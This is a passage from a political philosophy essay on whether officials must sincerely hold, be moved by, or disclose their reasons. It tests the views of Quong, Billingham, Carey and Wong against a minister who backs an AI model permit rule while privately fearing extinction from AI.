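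Neblo accepts that exposing a speaker's motive does not refute the speaker's argument. But he argues that making an argument is also an act, and a critic can object to the act, just as we can tell someone who knows nothing about nuclear reactors to stop making confident claims about their safety. He also thinks motives can damage a decision's legitimacy when enough people in the winning majority have no public reason they are committed to. Public reason is supposed to express respect for those who lose the vote, and he sees no respect in a majority that imposes its will "via polite lies".

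A chapter on Audi's principles, *Why Adequate Secular Motivation Matters* (2018), reaches a similar position with a different argument. It finds that most of Audi's case for the motivation principle supports only the rationale principle, and that insisting on secular motives would sometimes defeat the purposes of a secular political philosophy. But it defends a restricted version of the motivation principle, because religious motives can lead majorities to decisions that aren't neutral. For example, a religious majority could consider ten possible laws, each with an adequate secular case, and pass only the four that its church favours. Each law would be justified, but the legislation as a whole would favour one religion.

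This is a better argument than the appeal to character because it identifies an effect on people who live under the laws. It applies to patterns of decisions by a majority or an official with a lot of discretion, and gives little reason to object to a single vote or bill.

### Extending the principles to the minister

As Audi and Neblo wrote them, these principles hardly apply to the AI case. Audi is concerned with religious and anti-religious motives. The extinction reason is secular, and Audi says that people who find no religious reason on their list need not examine their motives further. Neblo's strong constraint requires people to set aside their comprehensive doctrines, and a forecast about a technology is not obviously part of one. Audi's rationale principle does apply, but the minister meets it if the security reason is adequate, whatever the minister thinks of it.

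We need a more general principle to cover the minister's case. Officials should advocate a coercive law only if the reasons they state would be enough to motivate them to do so without the reasons they leave out.

Neblo's own examples support this extension. The man who opposes affirmative action has no doctrine of white supremacy, just a dislike. Neblo also accuses Democrats from several states of giving in to industry and union pressure over fuel-efficiency standards and then citing road safety. Those motives are neither religious nor comprehensive, so he must be objecting to the gap between the stated reason and the real one. Anderson's criticism of Audi also supports the extension. Secular thought is divided among utilitarians, Kantians, libertarians and many others. Audi can reply that people who disagree about moral theory still share basic moral principles, but Anderson doubts that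 these are enough to settle every political question. If Anderson is right, it is arbitrary to check whether people's motives are religious while ignoring their other disputed convictions.

The extension also has drawbacks. Audi's arguments about religion in particular no longer apply. He worries about reasons that believers attribute to an infallible authority, that condemn outsiders, and that threaten other people's freedom of worship. A fear that a technology will kill people need not have any of these features, and Audi lists harm to others among the things for which a liberal state may restrict liberty. Neblo's free-rider argument also becomes weaker, because his free riders hide reasons that public reason forbids them to rely on. If public reason allows the extinction reason, the minister who hides it gains no exemption from a rule that binds everyone else.

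The general principle would also condemn much of ordinary politics. Legislators back sound bills because their party asks them to, an election is near, or a relative had the disease the bill addresses. We could limit the principle to reasons that bear on whether the law is good, which would leave out ambition and party loyalty. But then it would excuse the minister who backs the rule to win a promotion and condemn the one who backs it to save lives, which seems backwards.

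Finally, the minister can comply with the general principle by mentioning extinction, because the stated reasons then include the one that moved the minister. Audi's believers must hold back if they lack secular motivation, even if they announce their religious motive. For a minister, then, the general principle is mostly a demand for disclosure, and one may wonder why we shouldn't argue for disclosure directly.

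### Verdicts on the four versions

These verdicts assume the general principle, since all four ministers could satisfy Audi's and Neblo's own principles if the security reason is adequate.

Version 1 passes because the security reason alone would be enough to motivate the minister, and this view does not require the minister to mention a further reason for the same policy.

This view departs from Schwartzman's in version 2. The minister believes that the stated reason is sufficient, which satisfies Schwartzman, but would not have acted on it, so he seems to fail Audi's condition (b). This is not certain, because Audi's principles cover both advocating a law and supporting it, and the minister might well have voted for the same rule if a colleague had introduced it on security grounds. In a 1989 article, Audi also allowed religious reasons to guide which public issues people concentrate on,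 and the fear of extinction may have done no more than that here. Neblo's strong constraint is about judgment, and the minister would still judge the rule justified without the fear. Neblo gives grounds for objecting only when he writes about what causes people to take up a position, or to press it so hard.

The public does have some interest in knowing that the minister is in version 2. A minister who would not have acted on the security reason may neglect the parts of the rule that only security supports, such as checks on criminals' use of weaker models. That risk is a reason to tell people about the motive, but not a good reason to abandon a rule that the minister rightly thinks is justified.

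Version 3 fails the test of motive because the security reason motivates the minister somewhat, but not enough. Version 4 fails more completely because a reason the minister does not believe cannot motivate the minister at all. Both versions already violate Schwartzman's principle, so the test of motive changes the verdict only on version 2, where the test is least persuasive.

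## Whether sincerity requires reasons that everyone can share

Schwartzman asks whether officials believe their reasons, and Audi asks whether those reasons motivate them. In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), the political philosopher Jonathan Quong argues that people may support a law only if they believe it is justified to the others who must live under it. He thinks they can believe this only if the law rests on reasons everyone can share. If he is right, the convergence view, on which different people can have different reasons for the same law, allows people to be insincere with one another. Convergence theorists reply that we can sincerely think a law is justified to someone by a reason we reject ourselves.

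The minister offers a shared reason in every version of the test case, so Quong's conclusion does not directly rule out any of them. But the argument for that conclusion and the replies to it matter a lot in version 3, where some people may find the security reason sufficient even though the minister does not.

### Quong's argument

Quong builds on Rawls's statement that we should sincerely think our political views rest on values everyone can reasonably be expected to endorse. He takes this to mean that we must believe our proposal can be justified to other people, not just get them to agree to it. Tyndal (2019), in *Public Reason, Non-Public Reasons, and the Accessibility Requirement*, quotes the principle of sincerity that Quong derives from this. The argument runs as follows for two citizens, Alf and Betty.

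1. Alf may support a law L only if he reasonably believes that he is justified in endorsing it and that Betty is too.
2. Suppose Alf's only reason for L is Ra, which comes from his comprehensive doctrine, and Betty's only reason is Rb, which comes from hers.
3. Alf thinks Betty's doctrine is false, and so he thinks Rb is false.
4. People are justified in endorsing a law only if their premises are sound. Good inferences from false premises are not enough.
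5. Alf therefore cannot believe that Betty is justified in endorsing L, however carefully she reasons.
6. So Alf cannot sincerely support L, and by the same argument neither can Betty.
7. They could both sincerely support L if it rested on reasons they both accept. Sincerity therefore requires shared reasons.

Quong's principle also covers what people say. In politics, Alf may offer Betty only arguments that he reasonably believes she would be justified in accepting.

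The complaint against Alf is that he is content for the state to coerce Betty although he thinks she has no good reason to accept the law. This is not a charge of lying, since he may believe Ra wholeheartedly and have said so in public.

Quong gives two grounds for the principle. The first is that it separates public reason from manipulation. Someone who only wants agreement can use whatever argument works on the listener, but public reason is meant to find laws that each citizen has good reason to endorse. The second is respect. If we offer people arguments that we think are invalid, or that we think they have no good reason to accept, we fail to treat them as citizens who can respond to reasons and are owed a justification. In *Accessibility, Pluralism, and Honesty*, Baldwin Wong connects the first ground with people's rationality and the second with their willingness to live on fair terms.

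### Sound reasons and justified beliefs

Gerald Gaus answers arguments like Quong's with an example from his own profession. He thinks virtue theory is a mistaken account of the basis of social morality, and that enough deliberation could show this, but that his colleagues who accept it have considerable warrant for doing so. Suppose he is discussing property rules with one of them and points out that, on her theory, rule x is better than rule y. Gaus sees "no insincerity, manipulation, or deception" in this, because he has treated her as someone whose own well-grounded beliefs properly guide what she does.

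This seems right, though it helps that philosophers usually know which theories their colleagues hold. If Gaus had pretended to be a virtue theorist to win the argument, his colleague would have had grounds to complain.

In *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism*, Paul Billingham uses Christopher Eberle's distinction between soundness and rational justification to explain why the example works. An argument's soundness depends on whether it supports its conclusion, while a person's rational justification for accepting it depends on how it looks given their evidence and whether they have assessed it properly. Aristotle's belief that the sun orbits the earth was false, but he was justified in holding it given his evidence. We could not say this if justification always required true premises, as stated in step 4.

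Reasons for action can work in the same way. Charles accepts the authority of the Torah and so believes that he should not eat pork. Deborah rejects that authority, but she can still accept that Charles's faith gives him a reason not to eat pork and that it is rational for him to act on that reason. On this view, Alf can regard Rb as a reason for Betty even though it is not a reason for him.

Billingham calls the kind of justification that Charles has "open justification". We openly justify a claim to someone by showing that it follows from their present beliefs and values once we add adequate information, competent reasoning and some coherence. These corrections are needed because people overlook facts and contradict themselves, but they are modest. They supply information that the person could easily get and fix obvious mistakes, so that the person could recognise the resulting reasons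 as their own after what Gaus calls a "respectable amount" of good reasoning.

The philosopher Eric Mack makes a related distinction in Cato Unbound's *Talking To, Talking At* (2011). There may *be* a reason for Betty to give up a nasty plan even if none of her own goals or commitments counts against it. In Gaus's sense, she *has* a reason to give it up only if good deliberation would lead her from those goals and commitments to that decision. She can have such a reason without realizing it yet.

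Someone might object that public justification should appeal to the reasons that really exist. William Galston holds that we respect people by telling them "what we take to be our true and best reasons". On his view, a minister who thinks extinction is the best reason for the AI rule should give that reason first. Billingham thinks this shows too little respect for people as they are. A justification that would convince a perfectly rational and informed Betty is addressed to someone who doesn't exist, and the actual Betty may be unable to see any merit in it. He thinks Quong makes the opposite mistake by requiring Alf to ignore reasons that Betty is justified in accepting unless Alf accepts them too.

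Billingham also loosens the requirement. Because Alf cannot know whether every other citizen is justified in endorsing a law, Billingham asks only that Alf believe he himself is justified in endorsing it and that he not believe it *cannot* be justified to Betty.

His political example is a safety net for the long-term unemployed. A follower of Robert Nozick supports it because private property would otherwise leave these people worse off than they would have been in a state of nature. A follower of Rawls supports it because it benefits the worst off, and a Christian supports it because the Bible commands help for the poor. Each thinks the law is justified and can see how the other two reach the same conclusion from their own beliefs. They could admit this to one another and still support the law.

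A consensus theorist could answer that the three supporters of the law could probably find a shared reason if they tried. That may be true, but it would not show that they are insincere in supporting the law for their own reasons. The example is persuasive mainly because none of them is concealing a motive.

### False facts and unintelligible reasoning

Billingham limits which of Betty's beliefs Alf may rely on. If she accepts Rb because of a factual claim that Alf knows to be false, he would be insincere in claiming that Rb justifies the law to her. Aristotle was justified in believing that the sun orbits the earth, but someone who believes it today is not, because the evidence against it is conclusive and easy to get. We would disrespect such a person if we used the belief to justify coercing them.

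The same limit applies to reasoning. If Alf sees an obvious flaw in how Betty gets from her beliefs to Rb, or from Rb to the law, he can't sincerely say that Rb justifies the law to her. He also may not take her word for it when he can't follow the reasoning at all. She might be right, but he would be supporting a law that coerces her without seeing how that coercion could be justified to her.

Convergence theorists express this limit as an intelligibility requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines this as the requirement that a person's reason can help justify or defeat a law only if other members of the public regard the reason as justified for that person by that person's own standards. Accessibility is stricter, because people may have different reasons but must assess them by common standards. Shareability is stricter still, because each reason must be justified for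 everyone by common standards.

It is hard to say exactly which beliefs are intelligible. A reviewer asked Billingham about someone who relies on a mystical perception of God's commands. He thinks others could find such reliance intelligible if it belongs to a broader and reasonably coherent outlook, even if they consider it misguided.

The limit on false facts matters more in the AI case than the permission to use unshared reasons. People may disagree about the authority of the Torah because they have different standards for deciding what to believe, but even people with the same standards can disagree about whether a permit rule would slow down a hostile state. The answer depends partly on evidence, and the minister may have seen more of it than the public has. If the minister knows that the rule will gain only a few months, open justification does not excuse letting people assume that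 it will gain ten years.

But the limit covers only what a speaker knows to be false. Much of the argument about AI consists of forecasts, and a listener can be justified in accepting a forecast that the minister rejects, much as Aristotle was justified in denying that the earth orbits the sun, though someone who denies it today is not.

### Whether the reply depends on relativism

Quong replies that open justification assumes a moderate relativism about reasons, on which conflicting systems of belief can each be justifiable for the people who hold them. Many reasonable people reject this. Some religious believers think that the truth is available to anyone with a clear mind and an open heart, and that those who miss it have made a mistake. A theory meant for people with different philosophies should not require them all to accept a disputed doctrine about knowledge.

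Wong thinks this confuses what political philosophers must take into account with what citizens must believe. It is a social fact that people hold many well-reasoned and incompatible views. A Catholic who supports a welfare law because of the Bible and an atheist who supports it because of Rawls can each believe in a single truth that is open to everyone, and still see that the other's support follows from the other's doctrine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that theorists must accept that people can have reasonable grounds for incompatible reasons, but that members of the public need not have a view about this. For example, Deborah can understand why Charles refuses pork without having a theory of knowledge.

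Billingham also notes that Quong accepts that people who reason blamelessly from limited information can be justified in believing falsehoods. So Quong and the convergence theorists disagree less about whether open justification exists than about whether it is the kind of justification that matters when we coerce people. That question depends on what respect requires, so an argument about relativism can't settle it.

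These are good answers, but they do not fully solve the problem. Open justification requires that a belief follow validly from someone's doctrine and also survive the correction of obvious mistakes. A believer who thinks that atheists overlook something obvious cannot grant that atheism passes this test. She can follow the atheist's argument but cannot regard the atheist as justified. Quong makes the same point when he says that a reason can be intelligible without being justifiable. Convergence may therefore be harder to practise sincerely for some of the religious citizens it is supposed to accommodate than for tolerant academics.

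Wong accepts Quong's conclusion despite rejecting this argument for it, because he thinks officials hold power as trustees for all citizens.

### Tyndal's middle position

Tyndal agrees with Quong that public reason may need some rule about sincerity, but denies that such a rule supports a ban on unshared reasons. He thinks consensus theorists fail to distinguish between agreeing to a law, proposing it, and demanding that others obey it. Ari claims authority over Sky if he demands that she obey a law without caring whether she has any reason to accept it. But he coerces nobody by merely explaining why he favours the law, and his explanation lets Sky see what he really thinks. If he doubts that she can accept his reason, he might even have grounds to make it public so that others can test it.

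Tyndal condemns manipulation. In his example, Ari argues that Sky's beliefs commit her to a proposal. He knows that the beliefs are badly formed and that the inferences from them are invalid, but he keeps pressing the argument because it might persuade her. Tyndal points out that people can do this as easily with public reasons as with private ones, so a rule against manipulation does not justify requiring public reasons.

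The minister in version 4 uses a public reason to win votes without believing it. A rule requiring only shared reasons would have allowed the speech. Quong's grounds of respect and non-manipulation count heavily against the minister, but they do so because the minister doesn't believe the reason.

Tyndal also thinks the consensus view has an odd consequence for voting. Suppose everyone agrees to a law, but Sky agrees because of her religion. The consensus theorist must tell her that her agreement isn't good enough until she agrees for an approved reason. This requirement doesn't seem to protect anyone, since nobody subject to the law objects to it.

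Under Tyndal's own proposal, soft convergence, people may rely on unshared reasons, but everyone's reasons must meet shared standards of evidence and inference. Otherwise, he argues, far too many objections would defeat good laws. He imagines a man who opposes a ban on littering because his intuition tells him that litter raises property values, helps the environment and never endangers anyone. If people could choose their own standards of evidence, the ban would not be justified to this man, and it would be wrong to impose it on him. Tyndal thinks the intelligibility requirement is too weak to exclude such objections. If it lets people set their own standards of evidence, we could not criticise someone for believing that unicorns have colonised the summit of Everest, only for drawing bad inferences from that belief.

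Billingham's ban on relying on known falsehoods already excludes reasons based on unicorns, so the two positions may be closer in practice than they sound. Tyndal's version is better suited to disputes about technology, where the important reasons are mostly predictions. It would hold the security reason and the extinction reason to the same standards of evidence, and sincere belief alone would not be enough for either.

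But he limits his argument to ordinary citizens and leaves open whether officials must use only public reasons. The distinction between proposing and demanding is less helpful to a minister whose party has the votes to pass the bill, because people can reasonably expect that they will soon have to obey the rule the minister proposes.

### Justification without deliberation

Vallier (2010), in *Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason*, uses the convergence view to argue for a smaller role for deliberation and a larger one for the design of institutions. If a law is justified because each person has sufficient reason to accept it, people do not have to discover this by exchanging arguments. Bargaining or a court procedure might produce a justified result even if the participants never learn one another's reasons.

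This leaves individuals with few duties of restraint. Billingham, citing Vallier and Gaus, mentions a possible rule that people should not support a law they know cannot be publicly justified if their support is likely to get it enacted. This rule would almost never apply to an ordinary voter, because one vote rarely decides anything, but it may often apply to a minister who drafts bills and leads a governing party. Vallier's approach thus restrains officials more than citizens, but only in which laws they support. They may argue for a justified law however they like.

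Doubts about how much public reasons reveal lend some support to this approach. Vallier and John Thrasher argue that stating a public reason is a poor way to assure others of one's commitment, because it takes little effort. A minister who doesn't care about security can give the same speech as one who does. Brian Kogelmann and Stephen Stich think unshared reasons can give better assurance. Learning how another group thinks and arguing in its terms takes real effort, so it may be a more reliable sign that someone wants to cooperate.

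Billingham values deliberation more than Vallier does. He agrees that nobody is unjustifiably coerced when a justified law passes without debate, but he thinks citizens owe it to one another to engage with each other's reasons and to be ready to change their minds. He also thinks debate is the best way to find out what reasons people have. This gives him some reason to want the minister to mention extinction, because people can't respond to a consideration no one has raised.

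### Whether the minister may keep quiet about extinction

At first sight, the convergence view leaves the minister free to say nothing about extinction. It requires only that each citizen have a sufficient reason to support the policy, and a citizen worried about terrorists has one whatever the minister is worried about. Likewise, the Christian who supports the safety net would not wrong anyone by not mentioning the Bible.

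But the view also gives each citizen something like a veto. As Billingham explains in *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public justification*, a law is justified to you if, by your own standards and after modest corrections, it is better than having no law on the subject, even if you think another law would be better still. If you have decisive reason to prefer no law, the state may not impose the law on you.

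Quong's version of the consensus view gives people no such veto. In one of Billingham's examples, a law would reduce inequality but restrict freedom of choice. Belinda values both equality and freedom but thinks the law restricts freedom too much. Quong thinks the law can still be legitimate, because Belinda shares the values at stake and a reasonable ranking of them supports it. Billingham thinks the law is not justified to Belinda, because she has conclusive reason to reject it.

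On the convergence view, then, the minister's silence about the extinction reason is a problem if learning of it would make some people switch from preferring the rule to preferring no rule. Many people would still prefer the rule. Someone who worries about terrorists and finds talk of extinction silly may think less of the minister, but the rule will do as much about terrorists as before. Someone who fears extinction may think permits are a feeble response but still prefer them to nothing.

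The case is different for a person who would accept narrow export controls but reject open-ended control of AI research. If the minister will decide which models need a permit and how strict the conditions are, the minister's fear is evidence about how the rule will work. This person might well prefer no rule to one the minister will use to slow the technology down. By not disclosing the fear, the minister withholds information that bears on whether the rule is justified to this person.

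The definition of open justification doesn't handle this case well. It assumes people have the information they could easily get, and they can't easily learn about a fear the minister keeps secret. So the rule would count as justified to this person partly because the minister had concealed the relevant fact, which can't be right. The sincerity requirement gives a better answer because it depends on what the minister believes. If the minister thinks this person would have decisive reason to reject the rule once they understood how it will operate, the minister cannot sincerely regard it as justified to them.

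If experts dispute the forecast about extinction, a minister can't dismiss objections to the stricter rule by assuming that anyone who looked at the evidence would come to share the fear and welcome the rule. Billingham illustrates the problem with a law that requires new pollution technology in cars. One convergence theorist thinks the law is justified to everyone, because properly informed people would accept the scientific evidence that the technology works. Another replies that the evidence is disputed, so some people would still doubt it after modest corrections to their views and would think the law not worth its costs.

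The convergence view therefore lets the minister stay silent about the extinction reason when it makes no difference to what the rule will do, but not when it does make a difference and the minister expects this to turn some people against the rule. Quong's principle restricts the arguments people offer but doesn't require them to offer every argument they have, and his view does not treat each person's objection as a veto. So the convergence view may be stricter than Quong's about what officials leave out, even though it is less strict about what they say.

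Silence can also weaken support for the rule. Some people dismiss the security reason but would support the rule if they thought about losing control of AI. On the convergence view, this second reason may already justify the rule to them, but they may still oppose the rule because the minister has never mentioned that reason.

### Verdicts on the four versions

Versions 1 and 2 pass on both views, because the minister thinks the security reason is sufficient and other people can share it. Neither view requires that this reason would have moved the minister to act. On the convergence view, the permission to keep quiet still depends on how the minister expects to use the rule.

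The consensus and convergence views differ on version 3. On the consensus view, officials should argue from their own ranking of shared values, and on this minister's ranking the security reason does not outweigh the rule's burden on developers. The convergence view can be more lenient, because some citizens care more about security than the minister does and may have sufficient reason to accept the rule on that ground alone. The minister can recognise this as sincerely as Gaus recognises what follows from his colleague's virtue theory, and may tell those citizens that security justifies the rule by their standards.

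The split is not complete. Quong accepts that reasonable people rank shared values differently, so he might agree that these citizens are justified in accepting the rule. His principle about speech, taken literally, would then allow the minister to offer them the security reason too.

The convergence theorist's permission covers differences in how much people value security, but not mistakes about the facts. The minister believes that hostile states will have comparable models within months. Someone who knows this and still thinks the delay is worth having has a reason that the minister can appeal to. If listeners assume that the rule will keep these models from hostile states for years, the minister has to correct them. The minister also may not imply that they find security a sufficient reason, as a speech to the whole country that mentions only security would probably do. Brian Carey has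 proposed that officials who are honest about such things need not be sincere in the stronger sense.

Version 4 fails on either view. The minister may believe that the extinction reason justifies the rule to everyone, which would satisfy Quong's requirement about whom the rule is justified to. But the minister breaks Quong's rule about speech by offering an argument whose premises the minister thinks are false. On the convergence view, the minister wins support by relying on factual beliefs that the minister rejects. This failure is clearest if the minister has read intelligence showing that hostile states have already stolen the models. If the minister only has a hunch that most experts would dispute, listeners may be justified in accepting the security reason, and the minister could honestly tell them that the experts find it convincing. But in version 4 the minister presents it as the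 minister's own belief.

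## The view that openness can replace sincerity

Schwartzman's principle forbids the minister in version 3 to defend the AI rule with the security reason alone, because the minister thinks that reason is too weak. The political theorist Brian Carey, in *Public Reason-Honesty, Not Sincerity* (2018), would allow this defense if the minister also told the audience that he or she finds the reason too weak. On this view, officials may use arguments they find unconvincing as long as they say so.

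### Carey's honesty principle

Under Carey's principle, anyone who offers a reason for a political proposal should say publicly whether they believe that it is a public reason and that it is sufficient to justify the proposal. The principle covers ordinary citizens as well as officials, and it applies to any sort of reason, including a religious one. Unlike Schwartzman, who requires officials to have a certain belief about their reasons, Carey requires them only to report whatever belief they have.

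A bare "no" would not tell the audience much. The ministers in versions 3 and 4 could both say they don't consider security a sufficient public reason, although one thinks the argument weak and the other thinks it false. A speaker who wants to be understood would have to say which of these they mean. Taken literally, the principle also requires a declaration from people who do find their reasons sufficient. Little seems lost if they omit it, since we normally assume that someone who gives an argument without qualification believes it.

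In *Accessibility, Pluralism, and Honesty*, Wong describes Carey's defence of the principle, which addresses the two worries behind Quong's sincerity requirement, disrespect and manipulation. If Ada offers Ben an argument that she thinks no reasonable person would accept, she seems to be treating him as less than reasonable. Carey answers that Ada may be wrong about the argument, because the burdens of judgment affect her as much as Ben. She may be offering it to find out whether he sees something in it that she missed. If she has told him what she thinks of the argument and why she is raising it, she hasn't talked down to him.

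Carey defines manipulation as steering someone to the conclusion one wants by withholding information that would lead them elsewhere or presenting information misleadingly. Once Ada has said what she thinks of her argument, Ben knows to be careful with it. Carey concludes that the principle would "significantly undermine the effectiveness" of attempts to manipulate people.

This is plausible for misleading presentation but less so for withholding, because the principle covers only the reasons people offer. A minister could say, "I don't think security alone justifies this rule," and then refuse to say what else does, because talk of extinction would lose votes. That would satisfy the wording of the principle and still be manipulation by Carey's definition. Wong reads Carey as also ruling out hiding one's real reasons to deceive. In practice, the minister would find it hard to stop at the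 first admission, because people would ask what else justifies the rule.

### Reasoning from conjecture

Before Carey, Rawls had already allowed people to argue from premises they reject, through reasoning from conjecture. In conjecture, the speaker tries to show that another person's religious or philosophical doctrine is compatible with a reasonable political conception, even if that person thinks otherwise. Rawls insisted that conjecture be "sincere and not manipulative". Speakers must explain their aim and say that they don't assert the premises. They should also acknowledge that the misunderstanding they hope to clear up may be partly their own.

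Wong (2019), in *Conjecture and the Division of Justificatory Labour*, gives the example of Bernie Sanders, a US senator then running for president. In September 2015 Sanders spoke to about 12,000 people at the evangelical Liberty University. He is a secular Jew, but he quoted Matthew and Amos to argue that Christians should find extreme income inequality intolerable. He told them, "I am not a theologian". The speech did not move most of the conservative students, though some appreciated his sincerity and a few became supporters.

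Disclosure matters because it changes what the speaker asserts. Someone who argues in the ordinary way asserts a premise, asserts that the law is justified if the premise is true, and concludes that the law is justified. Someone who argues from conjecture starts from a premise the listener accepts and asserts only that the law is justified if that premise is true. A speaker who rejects the premise can sincerely believe this. If Sanders had posed as an evangelical, he could have quoted the same verses, but the students would have given his reading the extra trust they give a fellow believer. Disclosure removes that undeserved trust and leaves them to judge whether the conclusion follows from what they believe.

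*The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture* (Schwartzman 2012) develops Rawls's idea into a way of arguing with people who reject public reason, and defends it against charges of insincerity, cultural imperialism and lack of authority. Disclosure answers the simplest form of the insincerity charge, that the speaker pretends to share the listener's beliefs. But the speaker may still be biased and search scripture for whatever supports a conclusion they already hold. Wong replies that most people enter a discussion with views of their own, and that this becomes disingenuous only if they conceal them. He adds that people who argue from conjecture must be open to changing their minds, even about liberalism.

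The charge of cultural imperialism is that outsiders reinterpret a tradition to suit their own politics. Disclosure doesn't do much to answer this charge, since it only makes clear that the speaker is an outsider. A better answer is that believers remain free to reject the outsider's reading. They may not be free to ignore the law, but the state will often enforce it whether or not anyone tries to address their beliefs, and it seems more respectful to try.

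The third charge is that outsiders don't know enough to say what a faith implies. The political philosophers Clayton and Stevens report two of Schwartzman's answers. Speakers can set out their scholarly credentials. And if believers insist that nobody can understand the faith without living it, speakers can reply that a doctrine nobody can explain to outsiders is a poor basis for political power.

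Clayton and Stevens agree that open-minded conjecture with full disclosure is sincere, but doubt that listeners will see it that way. Suppose a speaker says, "I think there is good evidence against your belief, but if I held it I would support this law." This is honest, but the listener may conclude that the speaker thinks the belief is silly and just wants a political agreement. Clayton and Stevens also suspect that Sanders's audience saw less bias in him than it would have in a Muslim or an atheist, because Judaism and Christianity are historically connected. They would usually leave this kind of persuasion to people who share the listener's faith. On this approach, the minister in version 3 would leave the security argument to colleagues who find it sufficient.

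Conjecture works less well for factual premises, because listeners may rely on the speaker to know the facts. If the minister has seen evidence that hostile states already have the models, saying "I don't share this assumption" is not enough. The minister should also give as much of that evidence as secrecy allows.

### Honest disrespect

Wong defends conjecture but rejects Carey's principle. These positions are consistent because he treats conjecture as an addition to a public justification, not a substitute for one. His objection to Carey builds on the idea that officials are trustees of power that belongs to all citizens. As trustees, they must use that power for the common interest and must answer for their decisions with reasons that citizens can assess by common standards.

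Honesty guarantees neither. An official could openly admit to using public power for a party's advantage, or truthfully answer a citizen's question with a reason the citizen cannot evaluate. In the grocery store example, Ada told Ben frankly why she bought the ice cream, but he still had a complaint.

Wong thinks Carey applies the ethics of private conversation to public office. When you discuss politics with someone over dinner, explaining what you really believe shows that you take them seriously. Officials owe citizens more than this because they are using something the citizens own.

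A critic could argue that each citizen owns a share of power, rather than all citizens owning it together, and that officials answer only to the people who voted for them. Wong replies that citizens would then see their institutions as a compromise forced on them by rivals. Borrowing from the political philosopher Anna Stilz, he argues that people have a strong interest in seeing those institutions as their own work. This is a reason to want people to believe in collective ownership, but it is unlikely to persuade someone who doubts that citizens really act as one body.

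Wong also denies that honesty prevents manipulation. Carey's counterexample is a utilitarian professor who presents rival moral theories so well that several students abandon utilitarianism. She has encouraged beliefs she thinks are false but has done nothing wrong, because she might be mistaken and because, even if she were certain, students expect a teacher to give them the best case for each popular view. Wong answers that a class doesn't have to reach a particular outcome and that nobody's life depends on how the discussion ends. A legislator who encouraged colleagues to hold beliefs she thinks are false so that they would vote for her bill would be using them. He adds that officials usually know more than the public and are better at persuading, so a rule that lets them use more kinds of reasons gives them more ways to steer people. As for Carey's point about testing doubtful arguments,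 Wong thinks officials can do that in universities, clubs and learned societies.

The trustee argument is better than the manipulation argument. If the legislator has told her colleagues that she rejects her own argument, it is hard to see how she is manipulating them with it. The risk is greater with the general public, because a news clip may include the argument and leave out the admission. An official who relies on Carey's permission should therefore expect many people to hear only the argument.

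### A minister who gives both reasons

Suppose the minister in version 3 says that the rule keeps dangerous capabilities from hostile states and terrorists, but that this justifies the rule only when combined with the danger of AI escaping human control. Schwartzman's principle and Carey's would both allow this. Whether Wong should object depends on whether other people can assess the second reason by common standards.

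If they can, the trustee argument seems to favour the minister. Everyone has an interest in survival, and citizens can examine the forecast and reject it if the evidence is poor. Suppose Ada had told Ben that local customers like ice cream, but not enough to buy all those boxes, and that she also expected a hot summer. Ben might doubt her forecast, but he could check it, and he couldn't accuse her of treating the store's money as her own.

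If the extinction reason rests on something that other people can't assess, such as a private intuition, disclosure shows citizens that the minister is exercising power on grounds they can't evaluate. This is what Wong means by honest disrespect. Even then, he would object less to version 1, because he rules out only advocacy supported solely by inaccessible reasons, and in version 1 the security reason is sufficient.

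Wong uses the trustee argument against Carey's view that officials may offer reasons others can't assess. Carey also lets officials offer public reasons they think are insufficient, and the trustee argument does not count against this when another accessible reason makes up the difference. Wong says it is manipulative to persuade people with reasons one could not reasonably accept oneself. That applies to version 4 but not to version 3, where the minister accepts the security reason but thinks it is not enough.

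### Whether openness gives assurance

Officials who want to act justly may hold back if they suspect that others will take advantage of them. A society full of people who want to be just could therefore still become unjust because they don't trust one another. Political philosophers call this the assurance problem. On Weithman's reading of Rawls, officials solve it by arguing from public reasons, which shows that they are committed to shared principles. But Weithman adds the condition that others can assume the officials are sincere, which is already in doubt.

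In *When Public Reason Fails Us*, Kogelmann and Stich (2016) argue that public reasons can't provide this assurance, because they are too easy to give and it is often hard to tell whether a statement expresses one at all. They also think the requirements of public reason conflict with the fact of reasonable pluralism. Their alternative is a costly signal, an act that shows commitment because people without it would not find the act worth doing.

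Let b be what an uncommitted official would gain from being trusted, and let c be what that official would give up to send a signal of commitment. If c is less than b, the official will fake the signal, so the signal is no evidence of commitment. If c is greater than b, only committed officials will send it, provided they still find it worthwhile. A speech about national security takes almost no effort, so c is close to zero. In *When Public Reason Fails Us*, Kogelmann and Stich think that arguing from unshared reasons, which they call convergence discourse, takes enough effort to be informative. A more diverse society has more outlooks to learn, so they conclude that diversity makes assurance easier, whereas Rawls saw it as a difficulty to manage. They do not claim to give a conclusive argument for convergence discourse over public reason.

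In *Convergence's Democracy Problem*, Hertzberg (2018) replies that constituents influence their representatives, so nobody knows what convergence discourse costs a representative. For example, a senator who learns to argue from the Quran may be making an effort to reach a minority, or may represent a state where doing so wins votes. Observers can't tell whether c is greater than b, so the signal can't assure them. Hertzberg thinks the same influence makes it harder to show that officials who follow convergence norms will produce justified laws.

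The same logic applies to a minister who reveals a private fear of extinction, even though the minister is not arguing from anyone else's outlook. If the audience finds talk of extinction ridiculous, the admission loses the minister support, and someone who only wanted to pass the bill would leave it out. The admission is then good evidence of honesty, but it is not evidence that the minister cares about security and may even suggest the opposite. Hertzberg's objection also applies. A minister whose voters already fear AI may gain from admitting to the same fear, and people who don't know those voters can't tell whether the admission helps or hurts the minister.

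### Verdicts on the four versions

Suppose the minister tells a hearing, "Without this rule, terrorists and hostile states could get AI models that they couldn't build themselves," and stops there. Listeners will assume the minister thinks this justifies the rule. If the minister adds, "This is not my main reason," listeners learn that there is another reason and will probably ask about it. But they still don't know whether the minister thinks the security reason is sufficient, which Carey's principle requires the minister to tell them.

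| Version | The security reason alone | With "this is not my main reason" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sufficient, and enough to motivate | Passes | Passes |
| 2. Sufficient, but not enough to motivate | Passes | Passes, and corrects a likely false impression |
| 3. Real, but too weak | Fails | Still fails |
| 4. Not believed | Fails | Still fails, and may mislead further |

The passes in the middle column depend on whether giving an argument without qualification counts as implicitly declaring its reason sufficient. The added sentence is most useful in version 2, where the false impression is about the minister's motive. Carey's principle doesn't require the sentence there, because the principle concerns whether a reason is sufficient, not what motivated the speaker.

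In version 3, the sentence is true but leaves out the important fact that the minister considers the security argument insufficient. A judge who thinks two grounds are each sufficient, but prefers the first, could say the same thing about the second. To comply, the minister would have to say something like "I don't think this is enough on its own." Carey would then let the minister keep making the security argument to people who might find it sufficient. Schwartzman would also want the minister to state the extinction reason.

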